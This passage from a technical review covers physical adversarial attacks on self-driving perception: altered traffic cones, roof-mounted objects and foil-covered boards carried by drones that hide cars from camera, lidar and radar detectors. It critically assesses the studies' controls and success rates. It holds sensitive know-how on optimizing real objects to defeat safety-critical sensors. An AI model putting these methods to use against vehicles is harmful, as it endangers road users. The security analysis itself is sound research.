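| Copied from the current sweep | 0.395 | 0.246 | 58.6% |
| Generated for each sweep | 0.443 | 0.180 | 82.3% |

Past sweeps make the ordinary cone easier to detect, as expected. When the program generates them properly, they don't do the same for the altered cone. Its score is about the same as with no past sweeps, and the 95% interval for the difference is −0.032 to +0.011. The 77.9% success rate in the first row is probably too high. It covers all 181 placements, where the ordinary cone's average score is barely above the threshold, so some of the successes are likely to be cones that BEVFusion would have missed anyway. Copying the points instead makes the attack look 24 percentage points weaker than it is, with an interval from 15 to 33.

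For BEVFormer, the team kept the altered cone in the current image and changed only the cone in the past images. The attack succeeded in 155 of 181 placements when the past images also showed the altered cone, and in 129 (71%) when they showed an ordinary one. The model's memory of past images therefore offers only limited protection.

Sending gradients through the memory made less difference. Without them, the attack succeeded in 152 placements instead of 155, which could easily be chance. But the average score fell from 0.125 to 0.103, and the interval for that difference excludes zero. With the ordinary cone in the memory, the simpler optimization did slightly better.

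### Other distances, and no physical cone

All of these results are for a cone 6.5 metres away. A car braking at 6.0 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from about 20 miles per hour, so at higher speeds the cone has to stay undetected from farther away. Cui and colleagues tested other distances with separate versions of the cones, optimized for several headings. The table gives the average scores.

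| Detector | 5 m | 6.5 m | 8 m | 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInteraction | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BEVFusion | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| BEVFormer | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

BEVFormer usually detects the cone at ten metres. It also usually detects the cone turned by 45 degrees, with an average score above 0.5. A slow car would therefore often have time to brake. BEVFusion's scores fall with distance, which is better for the attacker, but the ordinary cone's scores may fall too, and the team doesn't give them for the same distances. Nobody tested beyond ten metres.

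AdvMTO also scores only one moment in each scene. It includes the past frames that the detector needs for that moment, but it doesn't count how many frames in a row the cone stays hidden, and it has no tracker or planner that could react. The older Apollo simulation is still the more direct evidence about whether an object stays undetected over successive frames, though it covers only one road.

Cui and colleagues leave building their cones and testing them with real sensors to future work. Their simulation can't show whether paint would affect the lidar, because it draws echo strengths from the same random distribution whatever colour the cone is.

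## Objects carried on a car's roof

An object on a car's roof, unlike the traffic cone, has to hide the whole car beneath it. If the attack works, a self-driving car may hit that car from behind. Because the car carrying the object moves, the attacker needs a universal object rather than one computed for a single recorded stretch of road.

Tu, Ren and colleagues, who introduced this placement in 2020, chose the roof partly because gravity holds the object there and other vehicles rarely block it from view. They also point out that people carry furniture and sports equipment on their cars, so a detector could fail in the same way without any attacker.

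### The lidar-only attack of 2020

The object hid 77.3% of cars from the lidar detector PIXOR. Separate objects computed against other lidar detectors hid 57.5% of cars from PointPillars and 32.3% from PointRCNN. PointRCNN proposes a box for every lidar point that seems to belong to a car, so a nearby car with many points gets many proposals, and the object has to suppress them all. The success rate against PointRCNN was almost zero close to the sensor and rose with distance, as the cars returned fewer points. The 32.3% average is therefore a poor measure of how well the object works at distances where a collision is imminent.

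The team found most of these shapes with a genetic algorithm, because several detectors process points in ways that block gradients. On a variant of PIXOR that allows both methods, the genetic search did about as well as gradient-based search. In the cone experiments, genetic search succeeded in only 9% of scenes. The limits on the shape may explain much of the difference, since the roof object could fill a box 1.4 metres wide, while the cone's surface could move only two centimetres along each axis.

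Knowing the type of detector isn't always enough for an attacker. The team trained PIXOR twice from different random starting points and computed an object against each copy. The first object's success rate fell from 77.3% to 53.9% on the other copy, while the second object succeeded about equally often on both.

They also tested ordinary roof loads, moving each vertex in a load's mesh by at most three centimetres. The table gives the share of cars that each load hid from PIXOR.

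| Load | Ordinary shape | Altered shape |
|---|---|---|
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% |
| Bicycle | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% |

An unaltered couch thus accounts for about a third of the altered couch's success. The optimization could also rotate the load freely and shift it by up to ten centimetres, so some of the improvement may come from a better position on the roof.

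A 2025 re-test by Cheng and colleagues gives more reason to insist on a control object. They optimized roof objects on KITTI for five lidar detectors and compared how much these objects and a plain ball reduced average precision. Their version of the 2020 method reduced the bird's-eye-view precision of the PV-RCNN detector by 2.3%, less than the ball's 6.5%. Their own improved attack reduced it by 14.0%. But when they tried the same objects on data from the CARLA simulator, the ball did at least as well as every optimized object on three of the five detectors. On one of these, SECOND, the ball reduced precision by 43.9% and the best optimized object by 43.0%.

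CARLA provided no bounding boxes for cars, so the team used each detector's own output on the unaltered scenes as the reference. Even with this limitation, the comparison suggests that almost any large lump on the roof can disrupt some detectors when the data differ from their training data. The improvement from optimization may not carry over.

### A roof object against learned fusion

In 2021, Tu, Li and colleagues extended the roof attack to MMF, the detector that projects image features into 3D and combines them with lidar features. They used 12,284 vehicles from KITTI and 77,818 from XENITH. A vehicle counts once for every frame it appears in, so there were presumably far fewer different cars. The XENITH recordings come from daytime driving, and the team counted only vehicles up to 70 metres ahead and 40 metres to either side.

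They optimized one mesh for each dataset, within a box 1.6 metres long and wide and one metre high. The table gives the share of detected cars that each object hid and the share of attempts that produced at least one false detection. "Lidar only" and "image only" mean that the optimization used gradients from only that sensor. The last row gives results for the 2020 method against a detector that uses no camera.

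| Object | KITTI: hidden | KITTI: false detection | XENITH: hidden | XENITH: false detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mesh | 5.7% | 2.0% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| Lidar only | 8.0% | 2.4% | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Image only | 26.1% | 3.4% | 42.8% | 10.8% |
| Both sensors | 32.8% | 4.4% | 43.2% | 11.8% |
| 2020 method, detector without a camera | 31.9% | 4.8% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The joint attack hides about 27 more cars in 100 than the random mesh does on KITTI, and 38 more on XENITH. Nearly all of the XENITH increase comes from the image, because adding the lidar gradient raises the share of cars hidden by only 0.3 percentage points there, compared with 6.7 on KITTI.

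The paper concludes that adding a camera to a lidar detector makes it more vulnerable. The XENITH results support this, since the best attack hid 43.2% of cars from the fusion detector and 23.8% from the lidar-only one. On KITTI, the difference is less than one percentage point. Results on both datasets, however, support the claim that a camera helps against an object optimized only for lidar. On KITTI, such an object hid 31.9% of cars from the lidar-only detector but only 8.0% from the fusion detector, MMF.

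Each object lost most of its effect on the other dataset. The KITTI object hid 14.2% of cars on XENITH, and the XENITH object hid 12.6% on KITTI. These rates are nine and seven percentage points higher than those of random meshes, about a quarter of the gain each dataset's own object achieved. The KITTI object also produced fewer false detections on XENITH than a random mesh did. One object can work on many cars, but in these experiments it worked well only on cars recorded with the same equipment as those used to design it.

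### False detections far away

Tu, Li and colleagues also optimized their object to make MMF report cars that weren't there. Some of these false cars appeared far beyond the nearby roof that carried the object.

This happens because the detector projects each lidar point into the image and attaches the image features at that pixel to the point. Suppose the object is ten metres away, and a laser beam passes ten centimetres to one side of it before hitting a wall at 50 metres. For a camera with a 700-pixel focal length, the point on the wall appears only about seven pixels from the object's edge, even though it is 40 metres behind the object.

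The team gives two reasons why the wall point can then receive features that belong to the object. First, a neural network computes the features at each pixel from a surrounding patch of the image, so the object affects pixels outside its own outline. Second, the lidar and camera record at different times, so the projection is slightly out of date. If the car is turning at ten degrees a second, a delay of a twentieth of a second shifts the projection by half a degree, or about six pixels.

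Mounting the two sensors in different places could cause the same problem. A lidar slightly above the camera can see over the object to a wall that the object hides from the camera. A lidar point on the wall then projects onto a pixel that shows the object, even if the timing and calibration are perfect.

Once the object's features reach a point 50 metres away, the lidar supplies that distance and the image supplies strong evidence of a car, so MMF may report a car there. The team's pictures show the projected features spreading out behind the object in a cone, with the false detections inside it.

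This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but not that it is common. The false-detection rates count false boxes at any distance. The detector without a camera had similar rates to MMF on both datasets, even though image projection can't have caused its errors. Counting false boxes by distance, with and without the camera, would show how much the projection adds.

A box counts as false only if it overlaps nothing the detector reported before the attack and has an IoU below 0.3 with every real vehicle, so the rates don't simply count misplaced boxes for the carrying car. A phantom car far ahead is usually less dangerous than a missed real car nearby, although it could make a self-driving car brake unnecessarily.

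An object can similarly affect newer camera-only detectors beyond its own outline. In one example from *SABER*, a mesh visible only to a right-hand camera disrupted detections in the left-hand camera's view. In other examples, the mesh made the detector report an extra car or label the mesh as two pedestrians. These are selected examples rather than measured rates, and SABER's object stands in the scene, not on a roof.

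### Cascaded detection and learned fusion compared

Because MMF isn't public, Abdelfattah and colleagues chose two open-source detectors, the cascaded Frustum-PointNet and the learned-fusion EPNet, which makes their experiment easier to repeat. Their joint attack hid 55.60% of detected cars from Frustum-PointNet and 63.19% from EPNet, compared with 24.39% and 5.45% for the plain grey ball.

The ball changes how these results compare. The table subtracts its rate from each attack's rate, leaving the percentage points that the optimization added.

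| Optimized for | Frustum-PointNet | EPNet |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| Image only | 18.4 | 43.2 |
| Both sensors | 31.2 | 57.7 |

The two joint attacks differ by less than eight points before the subtraction and by more than 26 after it. Frustum-PointNet has trouble with anything on a roof. Abdelfattah and colleagues suggest this is because its lidar networks were trained on narrow wedges of lidar data that contained little besides a car and rarely included objects on or around it. EPNet is robust to the ball, so nearly all of its failures require an optimized object.

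Subtraction understates how much optimization adds when the control ball already hides many cars, because those cars can't be hidden again. With the ball, Frustum-PointNet still detects about 76 cars in 100. If the optimized object hides every car that the ball hides, it also hides 31 of those 76, or 41%. The corresponding share for EPNet is 61%. The gap between the detectors is smaller by this measure, but optimization still matters more for EPNet.

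Both calculations depend on a fair control, and the grey ball isn't entirely fair for EPNet. It was smaller than the optimized object could become, and it had no bright colours, so it can't show whether any vivid pattern would have disrupted the detector. Tu, Li and colleagues used meshes with random shapes and colours, which hid only 5% to 6% of cars from MMF. If EPNet behaves similarly, bright colours alone probably explain little of the 63.19%.

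On Frustum-PointNet, the gains from the two separate attacks add up to 28.3 points, close to the joint attack's 31.2. This would make sense if its camera and lidar stages mostly fail independently. On EPNet, where shape and colour worked better together, the separate gains add up to only 43.7 points, compared with 57.7 for the joint attack.

### Which sensor carries the attack

In all three fusion detectors, optimizing for the image hid more cars than optimizing for lidar. But the studies isolated the sensors in different ways, so their percentages measure different things.

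Tu, Li and colleagues blocked one sensor's gradient but still rendered the object for both sensors. Their test therefore shows which sensor's feedback an attacker needs to design an effective object, but not which sensor the finished object fools. An object designed only from image gradients still returns lidar points, and some of those points may happen to help the attack.

Abdelfattah and colleagues tested Frustum-PointNet by putting the object into only one sensor's data. This test is unrealistic, but it isolates the sensor and suits a cascade like Frustum-PointNet, which has separate camera and lidar stages.

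For EPNet, they optimized only the shape or only the colours. This doesn't fully separate the effects on the two sensors, because changing the shape also changes the object's outline and shading in the image. Even with any help from the changed outline, optimizing only the shape (listed as lidar only, at 5.91%) was barely more effective than using the ball.

A better test would insert the finished joint object into one sensor's data and a control object of the same size into the other's. Neither roof study did this. The closest equivalent is Cui and colleagues' single-sensor test of their road cone, in which the image mattered more on DeepInteraction and the point clouds mattered more on BEVFusion.

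Part of the reason the image matters in the roof studies is probably that the lidar records so little of the object. Suppose a one-metre-high object rests on a roof 1.5 metres above the road, and the lidar is 1.7 metres above the road. According to Cheng and colleagues, the KITTI lidar's highest beam points two degrees upwards. Ten metres from the lidar, that beam is about 2.05 metres above the road, so nearly half of the object is above it. At 20 metres, the beams cover most of the object, but they are about 14 centimetres apart, so they produce only six or seven rows of points. In the image, an object 1.6 metres wide covers up to about 2,000 pixels at that distance, and the attacker can influence three colour values in each pixel.

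This can't be the whole explanation, because shape alone hid most cars from PIXOR with the same kind of lidar. The detector's use of the camera also seems to matter. EPNet resembles PointRCNN with image features added, and lidar-only attacks hid 32.3% of cars from PointRCNN but only 5.91% from EPNet. These figures come from two studies with different objects and optimization methods, so the size of the camera's effect is uncertain, but the results on MMF are consistent with it. Image features seem to make a detector less dependent on the shape of the points above the roof, but they also give the attacker another input to corrupt.

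### Hidden cars and misplaced boxes

The IoU threshold of 0.7 in these studies is strict. For a car four metres long and two metres wide, a box of the right size fails if it is more than 71 centimetres too far forward or 35 centimetres too far to one side. The car then counts as hidden, even though the detector has found it.

Frustum-PointNet always produces a 3D box once its image detector has drawn a rectangle, so a lidar-only attack can move or resize the box but can't remove it. Abdelfattah and colleagues found that Frustum-PointNet still detected a large share of cars at low IoU thresholds.

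The average precision figures suggest that misplaced boxes were common. A detector loses a correct box when it misses a car, and it also gains an incorrect one when it misplaces the box. Suppose a detector has a correct box for each of 100 cars, and a ball on the roof causes 24 failures. If all 24 boxes vanish, average precision falls to about 76%. If all 24 are misplaced and spread evenly over the confidence scores, precision and recall both fall to 76%, and average precision falls to 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%.

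The table applies this rough calculation to the cars that KITTI classes as moderately difficult.

| Detector and object | No object | Expected if boxes vanish | Expected if boxes are misplaced | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-PointNet, grey ball | 85% | 64% | 49% | 51% |
| Frustum-PointNet, lidar only | 85% | 56% | 37% | 38% |
| EPNet, both sensors | 89% | 33% | 12% | 26% |

Both Frustum-PointNet results are close to what misplaced boxes alone would produce. EPNet's result lies between the two predictions, which suggests that it missed many cars entirely. The calculation is only approximate, because the success rates cover cars of every difficulty and extra false boxes would also lower average precision.

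Roof objects can lower a detector's score more when boxes are compared in 3D than when they are compared from above, because height then counts. If the object's points lead a detector to draw a box 2.5 metres high around a car 1.5 metres high, the box can match the car perfectly from above and still have an IoU of only 0.6 in 3D. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that a plain ball reduced PointPillars' precision on KITTI by 7% when they compared boxes from above and by 26% in 3D.

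The headline rates count harmless position errors together with complete disappearances, so they overstate the share of cars that a self-driving car would fail to detect. For road safety, it would be more useful to measure how often the detector reports nothing near the car and how often the misplaced box leaves too little room to brake.

### Simulation and newer detectors

Tu, Li and colleagues tested their objects only in simulation, as did Abdelfattah and colleagues. Neither team measured how many frames in a row a car stayed hidden. Tu, Li and colleagues argue that a universal object can disrupt detection consistently over time, but they counted each vehicle in each frame separately when calculating success rates.

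Cheng and colleagues came closer to testing continuous driving in 2025, using PointPillars and four traffic situations in CARLA. In one, the self-driving car followed another vehicle, with random noise added to the simulated data. Average precision fell from 0.70 without an object to 0.37 with a plain ball and 0.20 with their best object, so the ball caused two thirds of the reduction. These are still averages over frames, and PointPillars doesn't use a camera.

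As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a roof-object test on the newer fusion detectors BEVFusion and DeepInteraction. The nearest experiments attack them or similar systems in other ways. Cheng, Choi and colleagues, in *Fusion Is Not Enough* (2024), attacked fusion detectors through the camera alone. Yang and colleagues, in *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), altered the camera and lidar data directly and reported almost complete success when they attacked every sensor a detector used. Alterations computed against one detector, DAL, also substantially reduced BEVFusion's performance. Because these alterations were digital, the results don't show how often a physical roof load would work.

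Given the results with Cui and colleagues' cone, the image may not be the easier target again. A roof object would also look different from a road cone in the past lidar sweeps that BEVFusion combines. Once the software has corrected for its own car's movement, a stationary cone stays in one place. A car travelling at ten metres per second moves 2.5 metres in a quarter of a second, so the combined sweeps would show the car and its load as a trail of points. An object optimized for single sweeps, like those of 2021, might therefore work less well, or the smearing alone might make the car harder to recognize.

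## Printed and built objects tested with real sensors

Nearly all the results so far come from simulated sensors. For the attack to work outside a simulator, a printer has to reproduce the dents, real light has to shade them, and the lidar's pulses have to come back in roughly the pattern the optimization relied on. To test this, Cao and colleagues printed a large cube and a small cone, but they report results for both sensors together only for the cone.

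### A full-size cube in front of a lidar

Early in the project, Cao and colleagues used a vehicle with a Velodyne HDL-64E, the lidar model used to record KITTI. They printed a full-size adversarial version of a 75-centimetre cube, put it on a little-used road, and drove around it manually, recording it from the front and from the left. They targeted the lidar network of Apollo 2.5, then the latest version. The network detected an ordinary cube in 84 of 99 frames (85%) and the adversarial one in 1 of 108 (0.9%).

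The difference is too large to be plausibly explained by chance, even though consecutive frames are nearly identical. But if the lidar ran at ten sweeps a second, the 108 frames cover about 11 seconds of driving past one print on one road. They are good evidence that this cube worked there, but provide little evidence about how often other printed objects would work elsewhere.

The control was also imperfect. The ordinary cube was a plain box, but the adversarial one looked like a rock, and Apollo 2.5 might have trouble with any rock-shaped object of that size. The two surfaces may also have reflected the laser differently, since only the adversarial cube seems to have been 3D-printed. A printed cube with random dents would have controlled for both differences.

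For this test, Cao and colleagues present only lidar results in their paper and count one detection of the adversarial cube. Their project page also lists a camera network and states that neither sensor ever detected the cube, though this may refer only to the frames in the page's video. They give no figure for how well Apollo's camera network detected the ordinary box. Without one, a camera miss would mean little, so the cube is evidence about lidar alone.

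### A miniature cone with a camera and a lidar

The team later lost access to the vehicle, and printing a metre-high cone would have required an industrial printer, so they built a 1:6.67 scale model in the laboratory. The cone was 15 centimetres tall and stood on A4 sheets printed with the image of a real road surface. An iPhone 8 Plus took the pictures and a Velodyne VLP-16 recorded the point clouds.

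Before passing the point clouds to Apollo, the team enlarged them to real-world size. A 15-centimetre cone 45 centimetres away became a metre-high cone three metres away. Both cones fill the same angle as seen from the sensor, so the same number of beams should hit each.

The team designed the adversarial cone to fool Apollo 5.5, using an image and a point cloud of the miniature scene as the background. They placed the ordinary and adversarial cones at the same 20 random positions within a square six centimetres wide. They also tested the adversarial cone on Apollo 5.5's camera network paired with Apollo 2.5's lidar network.

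| Result | Apollo 5.5 lidar network | Apollo 2.5 lidar network (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cone detected | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Adversarial cone undetected by both sensors | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Undetected where the ordinary cone was detected | 18 of 19 | 14 of 16 |

The bottom row is the fairest measure because it leaves out positions where the detectors would have missed any cone. Three of the 17 transfer successes came from such positions. At one position in the main test, Apollo missed the ordinary cone but detected the adversarial one. The transfer test was also fairly easy for the attacker, who already knew the camera network.

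Success at 18 of 20 positions is compatible with a true success rate of about 70% to 97%. For the transfer test, the range is about 64% to 95%. These ranges assume that the positions are independent, but all of them lie within a square that corresponds to only 40 centimetres of real road in each direction. All the trials used the same print, background and laboratory.

The cone's positions were also closer than the ones that matter most for a crash. At full scale, the cone was 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors, compared with seven metres in most of the team's simulations. Even with the hard braking assumed in the simulations, a car travelling faster than about 17 miles per hour could not stop within 3.25 metres, so it would hit the cone even if it detected it at that distance.

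A cone that close should be easier to detect, which makes the attack harder in one respect. But the team chose this area because Apollo detected the ordinary cone most often there. Apollo evidently did worse elsewhere on the miniature road, so the scene may have been difficult for the detectors even without an attack.

The team gives no separate counts for the two sensors, so it isn't clear how often each one detected the ordinary cone. The team counts the adversarial cone as detected if either sensor finds it, and probably used the same rule for the ordinary one. If the lidar network often missed the ordinary cone, the attack had to fool only the camera at those positions. A video on the project page makes the result more convincing. As the team moves the sensors around the cones, both sensors generally detect the ordinary cone, and neither detects the adversarial cone in any frame.

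### Dents smaller than the lidar's error

The miniature also raises the question of how the attack could have worked on the lidar. The table compares the size of the dents with the errors of the printer and the sensor. Cao and colleagues give a limit of two centimetres in their general settings but none specifically for the printed cone, so the first two rows assume that the printed cone was like the simulated ones. The last row uses the typical accuracy in Velodyne's data sheet for the VLP-16, about ±3 centimetres.

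| Quantity | In the miniature | Enlarged to full scale |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a vertex's movement along each axis | 3 mm | 2 cm |
| Average distance moved by a vertex | 4.9 mm | 3.3 cm |
| Print precision | 0.38 mm | 2.5 mm |
| Lidar accuracy | 3 cm | 20 cm |

The printer's error was about an eighth of the permitted movement along each axis, so the printed cone should have had nearly the shape the program computed. The lidar's error, however, could reach ten times the permitted movement. Enlarging the point cloud also enlarges this error, so Apollo could have received a cone with two-centimetre dents and distances that were wrong by up to 20 centimetres.

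The comparison makes the problem look worse than it is, because accuracy isn't the same as noise. If every point is three centimetres too far away, the cone appears slightly farther back but keeps its shape. Only error that varies from point to point hides the dents, and averaging removes some of it. If that varying error were one centimetre, the average of 25 points on the same broad dent would be off by about two millimetres, less than the dent's depth.

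Still, the lidar can't have measured the fine pattern of dents reliably. A laser spot doesn't shrink with the model either, so each pulse covered a proportionally larger patch of the small cone. If the adversarial shape fooled the lidar network, it probably did so through broad changes that affected many points at once, or through changes to the outline that altered which beams hit the cone. The noise may also have already made the lidar detections so fragile that almost any change could have made them fail. A printed cone with random dents would have helped separate these explanations, but the team printed only the ordinary and adversarial cones.

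At full size, the same lidar would compare much better with the dents, three centimetres against two, so the miniature was a harsh test in this respect and a full-size cone might do better. This would be encouraging for an attacker if the dents caused the success, but it isn't clear that they did. A test with a full-size cone and both sensors is still needed, and nobody seems to have published one.

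### Where a simulated object and a real one differ

Range noise is the most obvious difference, but it doesn't necessarily weaken an attack. Cheng and colleagues also ran their four traffic simulations without the random noise. In the car-following simulation, average precision without noise was 0.67 with nothing on the roof, 0.56 with a plain ball and 0.36 with the best optimized object. With noise, the ball lowered it to 0.37 and the optimized object to 0.20.

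Noise made both the ball and the optimized object more disruptive, but it barely changed how much the optimization added. Across the four situations, the best object reduced precision by 0.10 to 0.22 more than the ball did when there was no noise, and by 0.08 to 0.24 more when there was. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, which would be 20 centimetres if the unit is metres, far more than the two-centimetre dents on the cone. But these roof objects started from a ball 1.4 metres wide, so their large-scale shape could survive noise that would obscure such small dents.

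The same team also printed an object and tested it on a small car with a real lidar. They present this as evidence that their simulation approximates reality, but give only a picture of one scene and no success rate. The picture shows that a printed object can work, but not that simulated and real success rates agree. The team left real-world testing out of their standard procedure because it is complex, expensive and hard to standardize.

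### Pedestrians carrying everyday objects

*OBJVANISH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a lidar-only attack, gives a rough measure of the gap between simulation and reality. It was designed to hide pedestrians by having them carry a combination of ordinary objects, such as umbrellas, boxes and boards, so the attacker doesn't need to print a new shape.

Their program starts with short descriptions of a person, each combining a verb, an object and a pose. A text-to-3D model turns each description into a figure, and a renderer inserts the figure's points into a recorded scene. The program then adjusts the weight of each word to lower the detector's confidence. For the real tests, the team limited the objects to 13 they had at hand, and participants reproduced the computed arrangement.

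The tests took place at a driving test site, with people walking towards a parked vehicle that carried a 128-beam lidar. The team counted an attack as successful only if the detector drew no box or one with an IoU below 0.1. This criterion is much stricter than the one in the roof studies, which also counted a car as hidden if its box was moderately misplaced.

On PointRCNN, the attack succeeded 94.6% of the time in simulation and 84.6% with the real lidar, a loss of ten percentage points. The simulated sensor followed KITTI's settings, so it presumably had 64 beams. The team also gives a real-world rate of 85.2% for 64 beams, which suggests that the number of beams accounts for little of the loss. (They don't explain how they got 64-beam results from a vehicle with a 128-beam lidar. They may have deleted some of the beams from the data.)

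The people, poses and surroundings also differed, so the ten-point difference doesn't measure only the effect of testing in the real world. Across six detectors, the real-world success rate was 82% to 91% when people walked towards the vehicle and 72% to 83% when they crossed in front of it.

As with the roof objects, much of the effect may not need optimization. In simulation, randomly chosen descriptions succeeded 71.0% of the time on average over the six detectors, and optimization raised this by about 17 points, to 87.7%. Li and colleagues give no comparable real-world figure for people carrying randomly chosen things, but the 84.6% is probably due in large part to the fact that a person behind a large board doesn't look much like a person in lidar data.

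### Missing echoes, reflective surfaces and colours

The pedestrian study also has measurements relevant to two things the 2021 simulators left out, the first of which is missing lidar returns. On every detector, the attack's success rate was 4 to 11 percentage points higher with 32 lidar beams than with 128. Using fewer beams only approximates missing returns, since real returns don't disappear in regular rows. But the result supports the expectation that hiding is easier when a real object has fewer points than its simulated version, at least when the object has to hide itself or the person holding it.

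The other is the strength of the echoes. When Li and colleagues changed the echo strength of simulated pedestrians but not their shape, detection rates fell by six to 22 percentage points, depending on the detector and the scene. An unusually dark or shiny finish could therefore make a printed object do better or worse than its simulated version, even if their shapes match. Cheng and colleagues removed this influence by setting the echo strength to zero for every point. That makes it easier to compare shapes but doesn't show how much the finish would matter on a real car. They also note that echo strength values differ considerably between lidar models.

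Light matters more for a camera, because the printed cone's dents had to work mainly through shading. If clouds block the direct sunlight, the lighting formula used for the simulated images gives every patch the same brightness, whatever its tilt. Real clouds don't scatter light quite that evenly, but they would still weaken a pattern that depends on shading.

The miniature test doesn't address this, since the team worked indoors and used a picture of the same scene for the optimization. The pedestrian attack's results differed by less than three percentage points between cloudy and sunny conditions. But a lidar supplies its own light, so that result doesn't show how the weather would affect an attack on cameras.

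When designing a coloured object, a program can allow for distortion from printers and cameras by simulating it during optimization, but it then has to find colours that still fool the detector once distorted.

Print error matters least of these problems for the cone. The smoothness penalty reduced its average curvature from 1.68 to 0.69, about the same as the ordinary cone's 0.72, and smoother surfaces require less precise printing. Some triangles in the smoothed mesh still passed through others, but if the printer fills in the overlaps, the outer surface is mostly unchanged, and cameras and lidar record only that surface.

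### Boards that act on camera, lidar and radar

In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) carried out the test missing from the 2021 work, placing full-size objects in front of a camera and a lidar on a real vehicle. They also added radar. Instead of a printed shape, they used small cardboard rectangles covered with metal foil and a coloured pattern. The boards are either carried near a car by drones or fixed to it, to hide the car from a vehicle behind.

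Each part of the board has a different job:

- The coloured pattern changes the pixels around the car, as in earlier attacks with stickers.
- The board itself adds a small cluster of lidar points near the car and blocks some of the points behind it. The lidar network then receives an arrangement that it doesn't recognize as a car.
- The foil deflects radar waves, so that less energy returns from the car.

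In a later conference poster, Zhu and colleagues trace the lidar effect to their 2021 finding that arbitrary objects at a few well-chosen locations can fool lidar detectors, and the radar effect to an attack they published in 2023.

The radar part works because a car's radar has to distinguish real echoes from background noise. The radar sends out a continuous wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing frequency is higher, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the distance. A calculation called the Fourier transform turns the signal into a graph with a peak at the distance of each obstacle. Stronger echoes produce higher peaks, and the software discards peaks below a threshold based on the background noise.

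The radar on the test vehicle operated at 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of about four millimetres. Smooth foil reflects these waves like a mirror. If the foil is tilted ten degrees to one side, the reflection returns at 20 degrees to the incoming path, so at ten metres it misses the radar by about 3.6 metres. The foil only has to block enough of the car's strongly reflecting parts to bring the peak of the radar return below the detection threshold.

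### How the boards are computed

For a system that merges finished detections, Zhu and colleagues minimize

*M*camera + *M*lidar + *M*radar + *αN* + *βA*,

where the three *M* terms are the detectors' confidences that the car is there, *N* is the number of boards, *A* is their total area, and *α* and *β* set how much fewer and smaller boards are worth. As in MSF-ADV, the formula leaves out the rule that merges the detections.

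A conventional radar detector has no neural network to supply a confidence score, so the team constructs one from the height of the peak, *f*, and the threshold, *f*ₜ:

*M*radar = 1/(1 + exp(*f*ₜ − *f*)).

A peak two units above the threshold scores 0.88, and a peak two units below it scores 0.12. The score changes smoothly as the foil turns, so the program can follow its slope.

Before designing the search, the team measured how much each property of the boards affects a detector's confidence. They varied one property at a time on 100 KITTI scenes and recorded the average difference between the highest and lowest confidence.

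| Property varied | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Size | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Angle | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Location matters most for all three sensors, and for the lidar little else matters. The colours affect only the camera, and the team didn't measure their effect in this test because earlier research had already shown it was large.

The program therefore chooses the locations first with an evolutionary search, and then adjusts the colours and angles by gradient descent. Once the locations are fixed, the program no longer needs a gradient from the lidar network, so it avoids the problem that MSF-ADV solved with soft point inclusion. The program also removes parts of the boards that contribute little, which makes the boards smaller.

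In simulation on KITTI, boards computed this way hid the car from all three detectors in 94% of cases. When the team chose the locations at random but optimized everything else, the rate was 1%, although the boards had about the same total area. Placing a few colourful, shiny boards just anywhere near a car is therefore not enough. A genetic algorithm that searched over all the properties together reached 34%.

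### Results on a real test vehicle

The test vehicle was a Lincoln MKZ with a 32-beam lidar, a camera and a radar. It approached a black Honda sedan from 30 metres to 5 metres away, in two places. Two drones carried the boards, which measured 50 by 30 centimetres and about 40 by 25 centimetres. Their combined area was roughly a quarter of a square metre, perhaps a tenth of the area of a sedan seen from behind.

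The team used YOLOv3 for the camera, PointPillars for the lidar and a conventional detector for the radar. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector found the sedan. The last two rows come from a separate test with boards fixed to the car.

| Condition | Frames | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boards | 343 | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Two boards carried by drones | 351 | 7% | 4% | 0% |
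| No boards, separate test | 161 | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Boards fixed to the car | 138 | 1% | 6% | 0% |

With the drones, at least one detector found the car in 10% of frames, so the attack succeeded in 90%. The team gives no combined figure for the boards fixed to the car, but the separate figures imply a success rate of about 93% or 94%.

The attack worked better at longer range, which favours the attacker but doesn't show in the average. No detector found the car at more than 15 metres. At least one found it in 5% of frames between 15 and 10 metres, and in 24% between 10 and 5 metres. Close frames also seem over-represented. The camera found the car only in the last five metres of the approach, in 16% of frames there. Its overall rate was 7%, which implies that nearly half of all frames came from that stretch. If each five-metre stretch counted equally, the success rate would be about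 94%.

The team fed the detection results into Apollo's planning software to see how they would affect driving. The planned path stopped eight metres before the sedan without the boards, but led to a collision in both places with them. The team argues that Apollo's tracker would ignore the scattered detections at close range. This is plausible, but the team calculated the collisions from recorded results and did not test them physically.

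The attack also tolerated imprecise placement. The success rate stayed at about 90% when the boards were 15 centimetres out of position and 12 degrees off their intended angle. The drones' average errors were smaller, at about ten centimetres and five degrees. This tolerance probably helps explain why the attack worked outdoors. The dents on the MSF-ADV cone are tiny compared with the 15-centimetre tolerance, so the lidar's range error is much more likely to interfere with them.

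The detection rate stayed between 7% and 12% when the vehicle approached from slightly different directions, when another car passed, and at speeds from 5 to 20 miles per hour. The team concludes that speed has little effect because the software processes each frame separately. However, 20 miles per hour is slow, and at higher speeds the camera image and lidar points would match less well and the car would record fewer frames as it approached.

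### How far the road test can be trusted

This is the strongest physical evidence that one kind of object can fool a camera and a lidar together, but it covers only one target car and two places. The 351 frames amount to far fewer independent tests because frames within each approach are closely related. The attacker also knew the detectors and computed the boards for the chosen scene.

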